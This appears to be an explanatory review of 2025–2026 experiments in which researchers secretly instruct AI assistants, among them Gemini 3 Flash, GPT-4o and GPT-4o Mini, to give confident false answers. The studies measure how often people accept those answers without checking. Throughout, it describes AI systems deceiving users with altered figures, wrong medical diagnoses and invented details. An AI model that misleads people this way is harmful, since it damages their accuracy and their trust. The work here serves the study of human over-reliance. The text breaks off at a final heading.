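# Deceptive AI assistants as a test of human vigilance: how the experiments are built, what they find, and what they imply for AI search of video

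## What an experiment with a deceptive assistant tests

Experiments with deceptive AI assistants measure whether people notice when an AI system gives them a false answer. Researchers set up the assistant to answer wrongly, have people use it for a task, and record what they do with its answers. The method is part of wider research on how people use advice from machines. It has become more important as chatbots and AI summaries have become a common way to find information.

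Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people questions about online videos and gave some of them an AI assistant that had access to the same videos. One question was what percentage of the rooms in the Louvre have security cameras. The answer, 75%, comes in the middle of a news clip about two minutes long. Suppose a participant asks the assistant, and it replies that the reporter puts the figure at 40%. (The 40% is an invented example, but the researchers did instruct their deceptive assistant to alter numbers in this way and state them with confidence.) The participant can then play the clip to check the figure, or answer "40%" without checking.

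### Trust, reliance and vigilance

A participant who types in the assistant's answer of 40% shows reliance, which means using the assistant's answer as one's own. Because the answer is wrong, this is also over-reliance. A participant who plays the clip before answering is checking. Vigilance is the readiness to question and check what one is told. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the assistant will help.

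Trust and reliance are different things, and a questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in defining over-reliance as an action, not a feeling or an attitude. According to the paper, trust guides the intention to rely, but the act also depends on other things, such as the wish to save time or reduce workload. The participant who types in 40% may believe it, or may doubt it and decide that a question about museum cameras isn't worth watching two minutes of video. The participant would score differently on a trust questionnaire in these two cases, although the answer is the same.

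*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, and sometimes trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. A researcher cannot infer from either attitude whether the person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Vigilance is hard to observe directly. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026), Marcus Kubsch, a researcher in science education, argues that questionnaires miss it because people cannot report a check that never occurred to them. He argues that asking people to evaluate an answer also fails, because it prompts them to check when the experiment needs to show whether they would check unprompted. The experimenter therefore has to present a wrong answer without warning and make checking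 possible but optional, then infer from what people do whether they were vigilant.

### Why the assistant lies on purpose

An experimenter who instead gave people an ordinary assistant would have to wait a long time for it to make a mistake. In the video experiment, the helpful version of the assistant was right in 84% to 97% of its responses, depending on the round and the length of the videos. Each participant had nine questions, so someone who put all nine to the assistant would get about one wrong answer on average, and many people would get none.

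A larger sample would fix that, but natural errors would still be concentrated in the hardest questions. In every round, the helpful assistant was right less often about long videos than about short ones, and people without an assistant also did slightly worse on the long ones. The questions an assistant gets wrong therefore tend to be ones that people would have got wrong anyway.

A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose people without an assistant answer 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard questions correctly, and a real assistant errs only on hard questions. Its users score 30% where it erred and 90% on the easy questions. The bad advice lowered their accuracy by 10 percentage points, since unaided people score 40% on the same hard questions. Comparing the users' two scores would put the effect at 60 points, which wrongly includes the 50 points due to difficulty.

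Deliberate deception breaks the link between wrong answers and hard questions, because the experimenter can attach a false answer to an easy question and compare people who received it with people who faced the same question without it. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, give a medical example. They asked GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model, which disorder goes with a particular heart sound. The model typically gives the correct answer, an atrial septal defect. With an added instruction to mislead, it answered the same question with aortic stenosis and gave a short, medical-sounding reason.

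Hunter and colleagues want employers to run such tests on their staff. They compare the tests to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them. They define over-reliance more strictly than usual, as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A layperson who accepts the wrong heart diagnosis may not be over-relying by this definition, since they had little chance of doing better. The Louvre participant is over-relying, because they could have opened the clip with one click. Testing for this kind of over-reliance requires knowing something about how people perform without the assistant, which is a good reason to include a group that never gets one.

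### Four outcomes

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The table below shows how four invented people respond to 100 answers from an assistant, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Person | Right, accepted | Right, rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong, accepted (over-reliance) | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
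| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Accepts half, at random | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Checks when in doubt | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The person who accepts every answer gets 80 right without using their own judgment. If the assistant were right only 20 times in 100, their score would fall to 20. This is why Raees and Papangelis warn against treating good performance with an accurate system as a sign of appropriate reliance. The person who rejects every answer never over-relies on the assistant, so a study that measured only over-reliance would rank them first. But they are no more vigilant than the person who accepts everything, because they never find out which answers were wrong.

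Vigilance shows in the difference between how often a person accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The first three people accept both at the same rate, which is 100% for the first, zero for the second and 50% for the third. The fourth accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, a gap of 75 percentage points. Kubsch describes this contrast using two terms from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person tells sound answers from unsound ones, and the criterion is how easily they extend trust in general. The first three people all have zero sensitivity and differ only in their criterion.

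The table overrates a person who looks up all 100 answers in the source material. They would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, but using the assistant would have saved them no work. Kubsch counts this excessive checking as a failure too, and the experimenter can detect it only by also recording time or checking.

People made both kinds of error in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The second figure rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

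These percentages look much lower than those a deceiving assistant can produce, partly because of how over-reliance is defined. The teams had their own answer before they took the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise counts over-reliance only when a person switches from a right answer to a wrong one. By that rule, the participant who never saw the Louvre clip and typed in 40% did not over-rely, because they had no correct answer to abandon. The video experiment did not ask for a first guess, so only the broader definition (accepting a wrong answer) fits it. Rates from the two kinds of study should therefore not be compared directly.

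### Watching speakers and watching machines

Research on deceptive assistants draws on two older ideas about why people do or don't catch errors. One concerns human speakers. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They argued that listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but would be easy to exploit if they believed everything, because speakers' interests often diverge from theirs. They inferred that listeners can adjust their trust well enough to benefit from communication, since people go on communicating all the time.

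On this account, vigilance is compatible with trust and is the opposite only of blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because everyone monitors the people around them, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when somebody moves erratically.

A vigilant listener can judge the source, asking whether the speaker is competent on the subject and means well, or the content, asking whether the claim fits with what they already believe. The Louvre trial gives participants little basis for either judgment. If the assistant has answered earlier questions correctly, it appears competent, and nothing hints at an intention to mislead. Hardly anyone has a prior belief about the share of rooms with cameras, so 40% is no more suspicious than 75%. A trial like this mostly tests whether people consult the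 source material when they have no warning sign. A false date for a famous event would test something different, because some participants would already know the correct date.

Psychologists disagree about whether vigilance is always active. In the 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people believe first and evaluate afterwards. They showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When participants were distracted during the signal "false", they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. They cite later work by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, who used statements whose falsity would matter, such as that Patrick is a good father, and found no automatic acceptance. The same objection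 applies to experiments with deceptive assistants, because people who accept a false answer about a museum's cameras in an online study might be more careful with a false answer about their own medication.

The second idea, automation complacency, comes from research on operators who supervise automated equipment. It is a failure to monitor a machine closely enough to catch its mistakes. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the evidence, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This can happen even to operators who know the machine can fail, because they may be looking elsewhere when it does.

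The two ideas give different reasons why people accept an assistant's answer. If they accept it because they have judged the speaker and the claim, they should do so less often when the answer is implausible or the assistant has been wrong before. If they accept it because their attention is divided, they should do so more often when they have more to do, however odd the answer is. Both causes could affect a participant who has several questions to answer and a long video to search, so a wrong answer typed in by that participant does not by itself show which cause was responsible.

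### Fluent text without a reputation

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors in 2010, later argued from the same theory that people are hard to deceive. If he is right, widespread acceptance of an assistant's false answers needs an explanation. Kubsch offers one, accepting Mercier's view for human speakers but giving a reason why it may not apply to AI.

A person's fluency and confidence are some evidence that they are right, because being confidently wrong damages a speaker's reputation over time. Listeners can also ask what the speaker stands to gain and where the claim came from. A language model learns partly from what readers prefer, and readers prefer fluent, assured prose, so it sounds competent whether or not the content is correct. It also risks no reputation on any particular claim. Citations help only partly, since a fabricated reference looks just like a real one. In Kubsch's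 view, people are still capable of vigilance, but the cues they rely on no longer indicate what they used to. People must therefore judge the content itself, which they can do only against what they already know or are willing to look up.

The argument is plausible but largely theoretical, and Kubsch says that vigilance as a measured disposition remains untested, especially when the AI is confidently wrong. One objection is that an assistant someone uses every day does build up a record of right and wrong answers, and a user who checks occasionally can learn from it. The video experiment cannot decide between the argument and this objection. The researchers told its deceptive assistant never to hedge, and it had been helpful for two rounds before it began to mislead, so a person who believed it may have responded to its tone or to its record. Separating the two would require a fluent assistant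 with no history, or one that has a good history but writes hesitantly.

### The missing error rate

An experiment with a deceptive assistant estimates how likely people are to adopt a wrong answer when the assistant gives one. It can't show how often real assistants mislead people, because the experimenters decide how often theirs does. In the final round of the video experiment, the deceiving assistant was right in only about one response in ten. That figure reflects how well it followed its instructions and doesn't indicate how often the same model errs when someone asks it an honest question.

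Audits of systems in use are needed to measure how often assistants give wrong answers, and the rate will differ by subject. Kubsch cites one audit in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions to be unsafe. Multiplying such a rate by an acceptance rate from an experiment gives at best a rough estimate of how often people are misled, because the conditions differ. An accidental error may come with a hedge that the deceptive assistant was instructed to leave out, and people who have seen occasional errors for months may be warier than people who have just had two rounds of good answers. Møller and colleagues limit their claim to what happens when an assistant first earns trust and then becomes unreliable.

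## The 2026 video experiment from design to results

Møller and colleagues designed their experiment so that every participant could find each answer by playing a video. Some also had an assistant, which offered a quicker way to get answers. The researchers recruited 1,026 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and accepted only fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom. They dropped anyone who didn't finish or who failed an attention check, which left 917 people who gave nine answers each, 8,253 in total.

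The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. Three groups had short videos (under a minute), and three had long ones (one to five minutes). At each length, one group had only the videos, one also had a helpful assistant, and one also had the deceiving assistant.

Each session had three rounds, one for each topic: the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the history of the Olympic Games, and the 2023 loss of the Titan submersible. The topics came in random order. In each round participants saw three videos and three open questions, and exactly one video answered each question. One answer came near the beginning of its video, one in the middle and one near the end, so nobody could do well by watching only the openings. Participants typed each answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. They had up to 15 minutes per round.

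Participants could use the videos and the assistant as much or as little as they liked. The task therefore resembles an ordinary search more than do experiments that show participants an AI answer and ask whether they agree with it. But the researchers did not control who watched what, which makes the accuracy results harder to interpret.

Both assistants ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that can process a YouTube video directly from its link. The researchers told participants in an on-screen label that the assistant had access to the videos. The deceptive assistant behaved exactly like the helpful one until the third round, when the researchers changed its instructions, without telling participants, to make it give false answers. They count the first two rounds of this condition as helpful AI because the assistants did not yet differ. All the evidence about deception therefore comes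 from 301 people answering three questions each, or 903 answers.

The attention check came in the exit survey, after the deception, which could have biased the comparison. If a lying assistant had made people give up or stop paying attention, the researchers would have removed more people from that condition, and those who remained would no longer have been comparable with the other groups. The final group sizes give little sign of this. The two groups with a deceptive assistant had 150 and 151 people, compared with 148 and 156 in the groups with a helpful assistant and 165 and 147 in the groups without one.

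### Marking the answers

Participants answered in free text, so graders had to decide whether, for example, "half an hour" matches "30 minutes". The researchers used three language models as graders: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model received the question, the correct answer and the participant's answer, and judged it correct or incorrect. The majority verdict counted. The researchers told the models to accept typing errors, paraphrases and partial answers that contained the key information.

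Four of the researchers also marked a sample of 603 answers by hand, with two people marking each answer. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when markers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.87 among the humans, 0.89 among the models, and 0.91 between the human verdicts and the models' majority verdict. If 70% of answers were correct (an assumed figure), a kappa of 0.91 would mean that humans and models agreed on about 96 answers in 100.

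This validation has a small gap. The researchers compare the models with the "majority" human verdict, but two markers have no majority when they disagree, and the researchers do not explain how they settled those cases. If they left out the disputed answers, the agreement would look better than it was. Still, the marking is unlikely to have produced the main results, because the models' input did not identify the participant's condition and errors in a few percent of the marks could not create differences of 30 percentage points.

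### Accuracy

The researchers counted a video segment as watched if the participant had played more than half of it before answering. The table shows accuracy for long videos and, for short videos, the difference in accuracy from people who had no assistant. Of the long-video figures, the researchers state only 86.2% and 93.3% directly. The other four come from adding or subtracting the differences they report.

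| Condition | Long, watched | Long, not watched | Short, watched: change from no assistant | Short, not watched: change from no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86.2% | 49.6% | – | – |
| Helpful assistant | 93.3% | 85.0% | about +3 points | about +27 points |
| Deceiving assistant (round 3) | 81.1% | 17.1% | −9.4 points | −29.1 points |

People who had not watched the videos were about as accurate as their assistant. With the helpful assistant and long videos, they got 85% right, and the assistant was right in about 90% of its responses. With the deceiving assistant, they got 17% right, only slightly better than if they had copied all its responses, about 10% of which were right.

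People with no assistant still got half the long-video questions right when they didn't watch the segment. Some had probably played part of it, since playing up to half of it counted as not watching. Others could draw on general knowledge, as with a question about where the 1896 Olympics took place. The deceiving assistant led many people to type a false answer when they would otherwise have answered correctly from memory or a good guess.

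The deceiving assistant did much less damage among people who had watched the video. The 5.1-point drop for long videos may be due to chance, because the cell contains only 160 to 180 answers. A rough calculation that treats those answers as independent gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The 9.4-point drop for short videos is harder to attribute to chance. People who chose to watch may also have been more careful in other ways, so the table cannot show that watching protected them.

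The same problem affects comparisons down the "not watched" columns. The researchers randomized who got which assistant, but participants decided for themselves whether to watch. Without an assistant, people skipped the relevant segment for about 29% of the long-video questions. In the deceiving round they skipped it for 60% (in the paper's text) or 64% (in its counts of what people did before answering). People who skip a video when they have no other help probably differ from those who skip it when an assistant is available, and the fall from 49.6% to 17.1% is measured between these two groups.

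Comparing everyone in each condition avoids this problem. Weighting the table's long-video figures by how often people watched gives an overall accuracy of about 76% with no assistant, 88% with the helpful one and 40% to 43% with the deceiving one. These are estimates, because the weights and the accuracy figures come from slightly different counts. By the same method, the helpful assistant raised accuracy on short videos by about 7 points, and the deceiving one lowered it by 26 to 28 points.

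The helpful assistant raised overall accuracy on long videos by about 12 points, much less than the 35 points the researchers report for people who had not watched. The overall gain was smaller because most people without an assistant did watch, and they usually got the answer right. The deceiving assistant lowered overall accuracy by 33 to 35 points, slightly more than the loss in either long-video column. It gave false answers, and its availability had already led many people to skip the video, where they would have found the true ones.

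### Confidence

Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. It was slightly lower when people had not watched the video, but having an assistant barely changed it, even when the assistant lied. The researchers call this alarming because people who answered from the deceiving assistant alone were wrong more than four times in five.

However, confidence ratings hardly followed accuracy in the other conditions either. On long videos, people with no assistant were about 37 points less accurate when they had not watched, but their confidence dropped only modestly. So the experiment shows that people's ratings didn't reflect any awareness of the assistant's lies, but it doesn't show that AI made them worse at judging their own answers, since they were already poor at it, at least on this scale. The protocol also gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right,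 so they had little reason to revise their ratings as they went along.

One result suggests that the assistant did influence confidence. In a statistical model of the ratings, longer videos made people less sure of their answers, but having an assistant, whether helpful or deceptive, offset part of that effect. Apparently, getting an answer made people with a long video to search feel surer, whether the answer was true or false.

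### Time

The next table shows how much less time people with an assistant took than people without one. A negative figure means the people with an assistant took longer.

| Videos | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, helpful | Round 3, deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7.8% | 16.8% | 15.1% | −1.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 30.2% | 37.1% | 24.1% |

The researchers report headline savings of 10.5% for short videos and 25% for long ones, but these figures seem to include the deceiving round. Averaging only the table's figures for the helpful assistant gives about 13% and 28%, which is a better estimate of what an honest assistant saves.

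When the assistant began to lie, the time saving disappeared for short videos and shrank by 13 points for long ones. Møller and colleagues suggest that some participants grew suspicious and spent the extra time verifying its answers. Participants' behavior supports this explanation. In the deceiving round, they asked the assistant and then watched the segment for 15.7% of short-video answers, about twice the share with the helpful assistant. The extra time alone would be weaker evidence, because people might also take longer if a false answer confused them or if they asked the assistant a second time.

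The extra time did not make up for the false answers. As a group, people with short videos and a deceiving assistant took about as long as people with no assistant, but their accuracy was more than 25 points lower.

### What the regression adds

The researchers also ran a regression, a method that estimates how much accuracy changes with one factor while holding the others constant. Each data point is one person's score in one round, measured as the number correct out of three. With 917 people and three rounds, there are 2,751 scores. The factors are the type of assistant, the length of the videos, the topic, the round, and the participant's age, gender, education and political affiliation. The model also allows the assistant's effect to differ between short and long videos.

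The regression rightly leaves out whether people watched, so its estimate of the effect of being given an assistant includes any effect on how much people watch. It makes the rough overall comparison above more rigorously, with a similar result. The deceiving assistant has the largest negative effect of any factor. The helpful assistant has a positive effect, mainly because it helps with long videos, where there is more material to search.

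Accuracy also rose after the first round, probably because people had got used to the task. The assistant deceived people only in round 3, when they should have been at their best, so comparing their answers under deception with answers from all three rounds would slightly understate the harm. The regression therefore adjusts for the round. Questions about the Olympics were easier than the rest, but the order of topics was random, so they were no more likely to fall in the deceiving round than in any other.

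In the regression, people who described their politics as "conservative" or "other" also had slightly lower accuracy. This finding calls for caution because each participant contributes three scores, and the model as the researchers describe it has no term for the individual. If the model treats one person's three scores as if they came from three people, small differences between groups will look more certain than they are. This could affect the political finding, but the effect of the deceiving assistant is far too large for it to matter much.

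### The two helpful rounds

The deceiving groups always had two helpful rounds first, so the experiment cannot show what a deceptive assistant does to people who have just started using it, as Møller and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison in round 3 is still valid because people with the helpful assistant had also had two good rounds, so any difference between the two conditions at that point comes from the switch to deception. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage depended on the good rounds.

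The timing of the deception could have affected the results a lot. Between the first and third rounds, the share of answers for which people asked the assistant without watching the segment rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones, so the deception began when people were least inclined to watch. If the assistant had lied from the first question, participants would still have been playing more of the videos and would have had no reason yet to think well of it. Another group with the deceiving assistant in round 1 would have tested the effect of timing at modest cost.

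The final round also has only three questions, so people have few chances to catch the assistant in a lie and change how they use it. Someone who discovered the first false answer and then ignored the assistant would count as deceived once and careful twice, and the averages would not distinguish them from someone who happened to check two of the three answers. With a longer deceptive phase, the researchers could have seen whether people recover after being deceived.

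### Paid participants and low stakes

People on Prolific differ from the general public in ways that could affect the results. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same survey to a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one. The Prolific sample was more educated and more liberal, and reported more experience with AI. Møller and colleagues suspect that familiarity with technology makes Prolific participants more willing to rely on an assistant. That is plausible, but the direction of the bias is uncertain, because people who often use chatbots have also had more chances to see them make mistakes, which could make them rely on an assistant less.

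Participants could also have used their own chatbot in another window. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of AI help in under 10% of survey responses on Prolific, against more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Their surveys had only 250 respondents in total. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on much more data, including the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users matched to 712,930 submissions on Prolific. Earlier estimates of AI use ranged from 0% to 35%.

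Outside help of this kind would probably make the measured effects too small. If people without an assistant secretly consulted a chatbot, they would score better, and the study's helpful assistant would appear to add less. People with the deceiving assistant might learn the truth from a chatbot, which would make the deception appear less harmful. Outside help is therefore unlikely to have caused the large fall in accuracy.

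The low stakes are a more serious limit. The researchers paid participants $16.28 an hour and describe no bonus for correct answers. It is fairly sensible for someone who wants to finish a 20-minute study to accept a quick answer from an assistant that has been reliable so far. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), participants sought and followed wrong AI advice less often when accuracy earned them money and errors cost them money. Rewards for accuracy did not remove the AI's influence in those experiments, but they might have reduced the losses in the video experiment too.

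### One model and three topics

The experiment needed an assistant that was mostly right in one condition and mostly wrong in the other, and a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, was enough to provide both. However, a model with a different tone might have been more or less persuasive.

The choice of material is more restrictive. The researchers picked 18 videos by hand, six on each of three topics, and wrote three questions about each video. The topics had been in the news or were widely known, and nearly all of the 54 questions have a short factual answer, such as a number, a name or a place. A participant who doubts such an answer knows what to look for and can check it within a few minutes. Checking an assistant's summary of a long interview would take much more work, because the viewer would have to judge what the speaker meant and whether the summary left out anything important.

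## Choosing the questions and what participants may do with them

The careful response differs between tasks, so accepting a wrong answer means something different in each. A participant who doubts an answer about the Louvre clip can play the clip. Other experiments with unreliable assistants don't use a clip, and some of them set puzzles, so a careful participant checks the assistant's answer by working through the problem. Others ask for facts that nobody can reason out and supply no source, which leaves "I don't know" as the careful response.

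The experimenter also decides whether participants must look at the assistant's answer and whether they earn anything for being right. Two sets of experiments from 2026 show how much these decisions affect the results.

### Checking by thinking

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In one of the original puzzles, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days, and participants have to work out how long it takes to cover half the lake.

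The patch doubles every day and covers the lake on day 48, so it covers half the lake on day 47. Many people think of 24 days, half of 48, but a patch that covered half the lake on day 24 would cover all of it on day 25. If an assistant answers 24, the participant can catch the mistake with a few seconds of thought, without checking a source.

Shaw and Nave adapted seven such puzzles from a reworded version of the test, because frequent study participants often know the originals. They put OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle and let participants use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each puzzle, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. They preregistered their three experiments, which means they filed their hypotheses in advance. Including a small online replication, the data cover 1,372 people and 9,593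 trials (a trial is one person's attempt at one puzzle).

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without an assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. These last two figures include trials on which people never opened the chat. They consulted the assistant on slightly more than half the trials, and when they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

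The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answer was always the one that people tend to reach on their own. Unaided participants got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many who gave the assistant's wrong answer would have given it anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all trials, but people asked for it on only 52.8% of them. Assuming the assistant had no effect when people didn't ask, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did. The assistant therefore caused roughly 27 of the 80 wrong answers that people adopted per 100 consultations.

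Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They count it whenever someone consults the assistant, receives a wrong answer and gives that answer. Across the experiments, participants did so on 73% of the trials where they consulted the assistant and it was wrong. The count includes anyone who had already reached the wrong answer to the lake puzzle, 24 days, before seeing the same answer from the assistant. An experimenter could avoid this by using a false answer that few people reach alone, such as 36 days, but participants might also find it easier to reject.

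Some participants may also have tried to check and failed. Stupple et al. (2017) found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy among 391 people, although psychologists often treat errors on this test as a sign that people didn't bother to think. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often. They may have checked more, or been better at recognizing the error when they checked. Researchers can't use the puzzles to separate vigilance from ability. Ability matters less when the task is to check a number in a news clip, which almost anyone can do.

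Access to the assistant raised participants' confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and the difference was smaller, 82 against 78. They were right more often when they felt more confident.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the assistant on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the unaided comparison. Accuracy on that puzzle was 46.9% without a time limit and 32.6% with one.

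People under a countdown consulted the assistant slightly less often than others (50% of trials against 54%) and adopted its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%), although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance. The bigger change was in what they did after rejecting a wrong answer. Across the pooled experiments, people under time pressure who got wrong advice replaced it with the right answer only 6% of the time, about 12 points less than people without time pressure. In another 14% of cases, they rejected the advice and still got the puzzle wrong. Some of these cases may have been timeouts, which Shaw and Nave counted as errors. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy could easily mistake the extra errors for greater reliance.

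Time pressure also made good advice more valuable. Under the countdown, people who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles on which it gave correct advice, while people who used it once or never solved only 34% of the puzzles. Participants chose how often to use the assistant, so the difference is not purely an effect of the advice.

The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would help people judge the assistant's advice. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people on Prolific. They paid one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told its members after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice it received, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. It also adopted slightly more of the right advice, 92.2% against 87.6%, so its members were better at telling right advice from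 wrong, not just warier of the assistant. Because payment and feedback always came together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

The result looks less encouraging when compared with how people did alone. The paid group scored 64.2% on the single unaided puzzle and 45.5% on puzzles with wrong advice, about 19 points lower. The unpaid group scored 42.4% and 30.7%, about 12 points lower. Because each person attempted only one unaided puzzle, the difference between the groups' declines could be chance. Still, the comparison gives no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, even though rejections of wrong advice doubled.

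### When the careful answer is "I don't know"

The puzzle results don't show whether an assistant makes people answer when they would otherwise have admitted ignorance. The video experiment can't show it either, because the graders marked every response as correct or incorrect, so "I don't know" would have counted as an error. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues reported five experiments with 3,132 people in which the main measure was whether participants declined to answer.

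The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the pet that Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. They provided no clips. Participants could type an answer, say they didn't know or leave the box empty. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as declining to answer, but not a hesitant guess such as "green?".

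Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that a language model would tend to invent them without being instructed to mislead. Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun, got them wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live, but about 10% of requests failed. After that, the researchers showed one of three recorded answers at random. For example, Asenath has a cat, and the recorded answers were a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

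In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they worked without the assistant and 6% when they had it. In the replication with recorded answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

 

The last three of the five experiments added payments. In the fourth, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, and an on-screen note reminded them of this rule at every question. The fifth used the same payments but displayed the assistant's answer automatically. The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions in both experiments. The "wrong" column is 100 minus the sum of the two figures the researchers report.

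| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant, unpaid (fourth experiment) | 27.8 | 40.5 | 31.7 |
| Assistant on request, unpaid | 10.5 | 87.8 | 1.7 |
| No assistant, paid | 26.9 | 32.4 | 40.7 |
| Assistant on request, paid | 16.0 | 76.2 | 7.8 |
| No assistant, unpaid (fifth experiment) | 27.1 | 38.4 | 34.5 |
| Assistant's answer always shown, unpaid | 7.2 | 91.6 | 1.2 |
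| No assistant, paid | 27.1 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Assistant's answer always shown, paid | 14.3 | 78.6 | 7.1 |

In the unpaid groups of the fourth experiment, the assistant lowered correct answers by 17 per 100 questions and raised wrong answers by 47. Of those 47 additional wrong answers, 30 were to questions that people would otherwise have declined. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because it counts a declined question and a wrong answer as the same failure.

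The scores probably exaggerate the harm to accuracy, because the researchers accepted vague answers. The heroine of *Like a Cat on a Highway* drives a blue Toyota, and "a car" counted as correct, while the assistant's "Fiat 500" was wrong. An unaided guess could therefore earn a mark that a more specific suggestion lost. Two of the 18 recorded suggestions, a green turtle and a mostly white uniform, also matched accepted answers, so a person who copied every suggestion could score about 11%. The unpaid groups with an assistant did about as well, scoring between 7% and 11%. The rates of declining are a firmer result because they don't depend on the marking.

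Confidence rose much more than it did with the puzzles. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 30 out of 100 without the assistant and 76 with it. Their unaided confidence started low because most people know when they can't remember a turtle's color. With the puzzles, someone who has just thought of an answer such as 24 days already feels fairly sure before seeing the assistant's.

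Showing the assistant's answer automatically made little difference to how often people declined, probably because those who had to ask for it did so on about five of the six questions. Automatic display could matter more with the puzzles, where people asked only about half the time. It also means that the acceptance rate covers all participants, rather than only those who chose to ask, who may trust the assistant more. Optional use is still better for studying a chatbot that people have to open, while automatic display resembles an AI summary at the top of a page of search results.

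### What a payment rule rewards

The payments determine when declining is the better choice. Suppose a right answer earns *R*, a wrong one costs *L* and declining pays nothing. A person whose chance of being right is *p* can expect to gain *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* by answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*R* + *L*). If *R* and *L* are both 10 cents, the threshold is 50%. Raising the penalty to 30 cents would raise the threshold to 75%. Shaw and Nave charged nothing for errors, so their participants always did best to guess.

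Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that the assistant would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments with payments. In the fourth experiment, payment raised the rate of declining by 9 points without the assistant and by 6 points with it, a difference well within chance. People with the assistant still declined far less often than people without it.

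Payment also led people to consult the assistant on fewer questions (4.5 out of six instead of 5.3) and raised their accuracy from 10.5% to 16.0%. It didn't change the accuracy of people without an assistant, since extra effort can't recover a detail they never noticed. In the puzzle experiment, payment and feedback together were associated with a 22-point gain in unaided accuracy. A reward for accuracy can do more in a task where effort leads to the answer.

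Even so, under the rule they were given, the paid participants with an assistant would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without an assistant. They would have lost nothing by declining all six.

### Is it a mistake to believe a good assistant?

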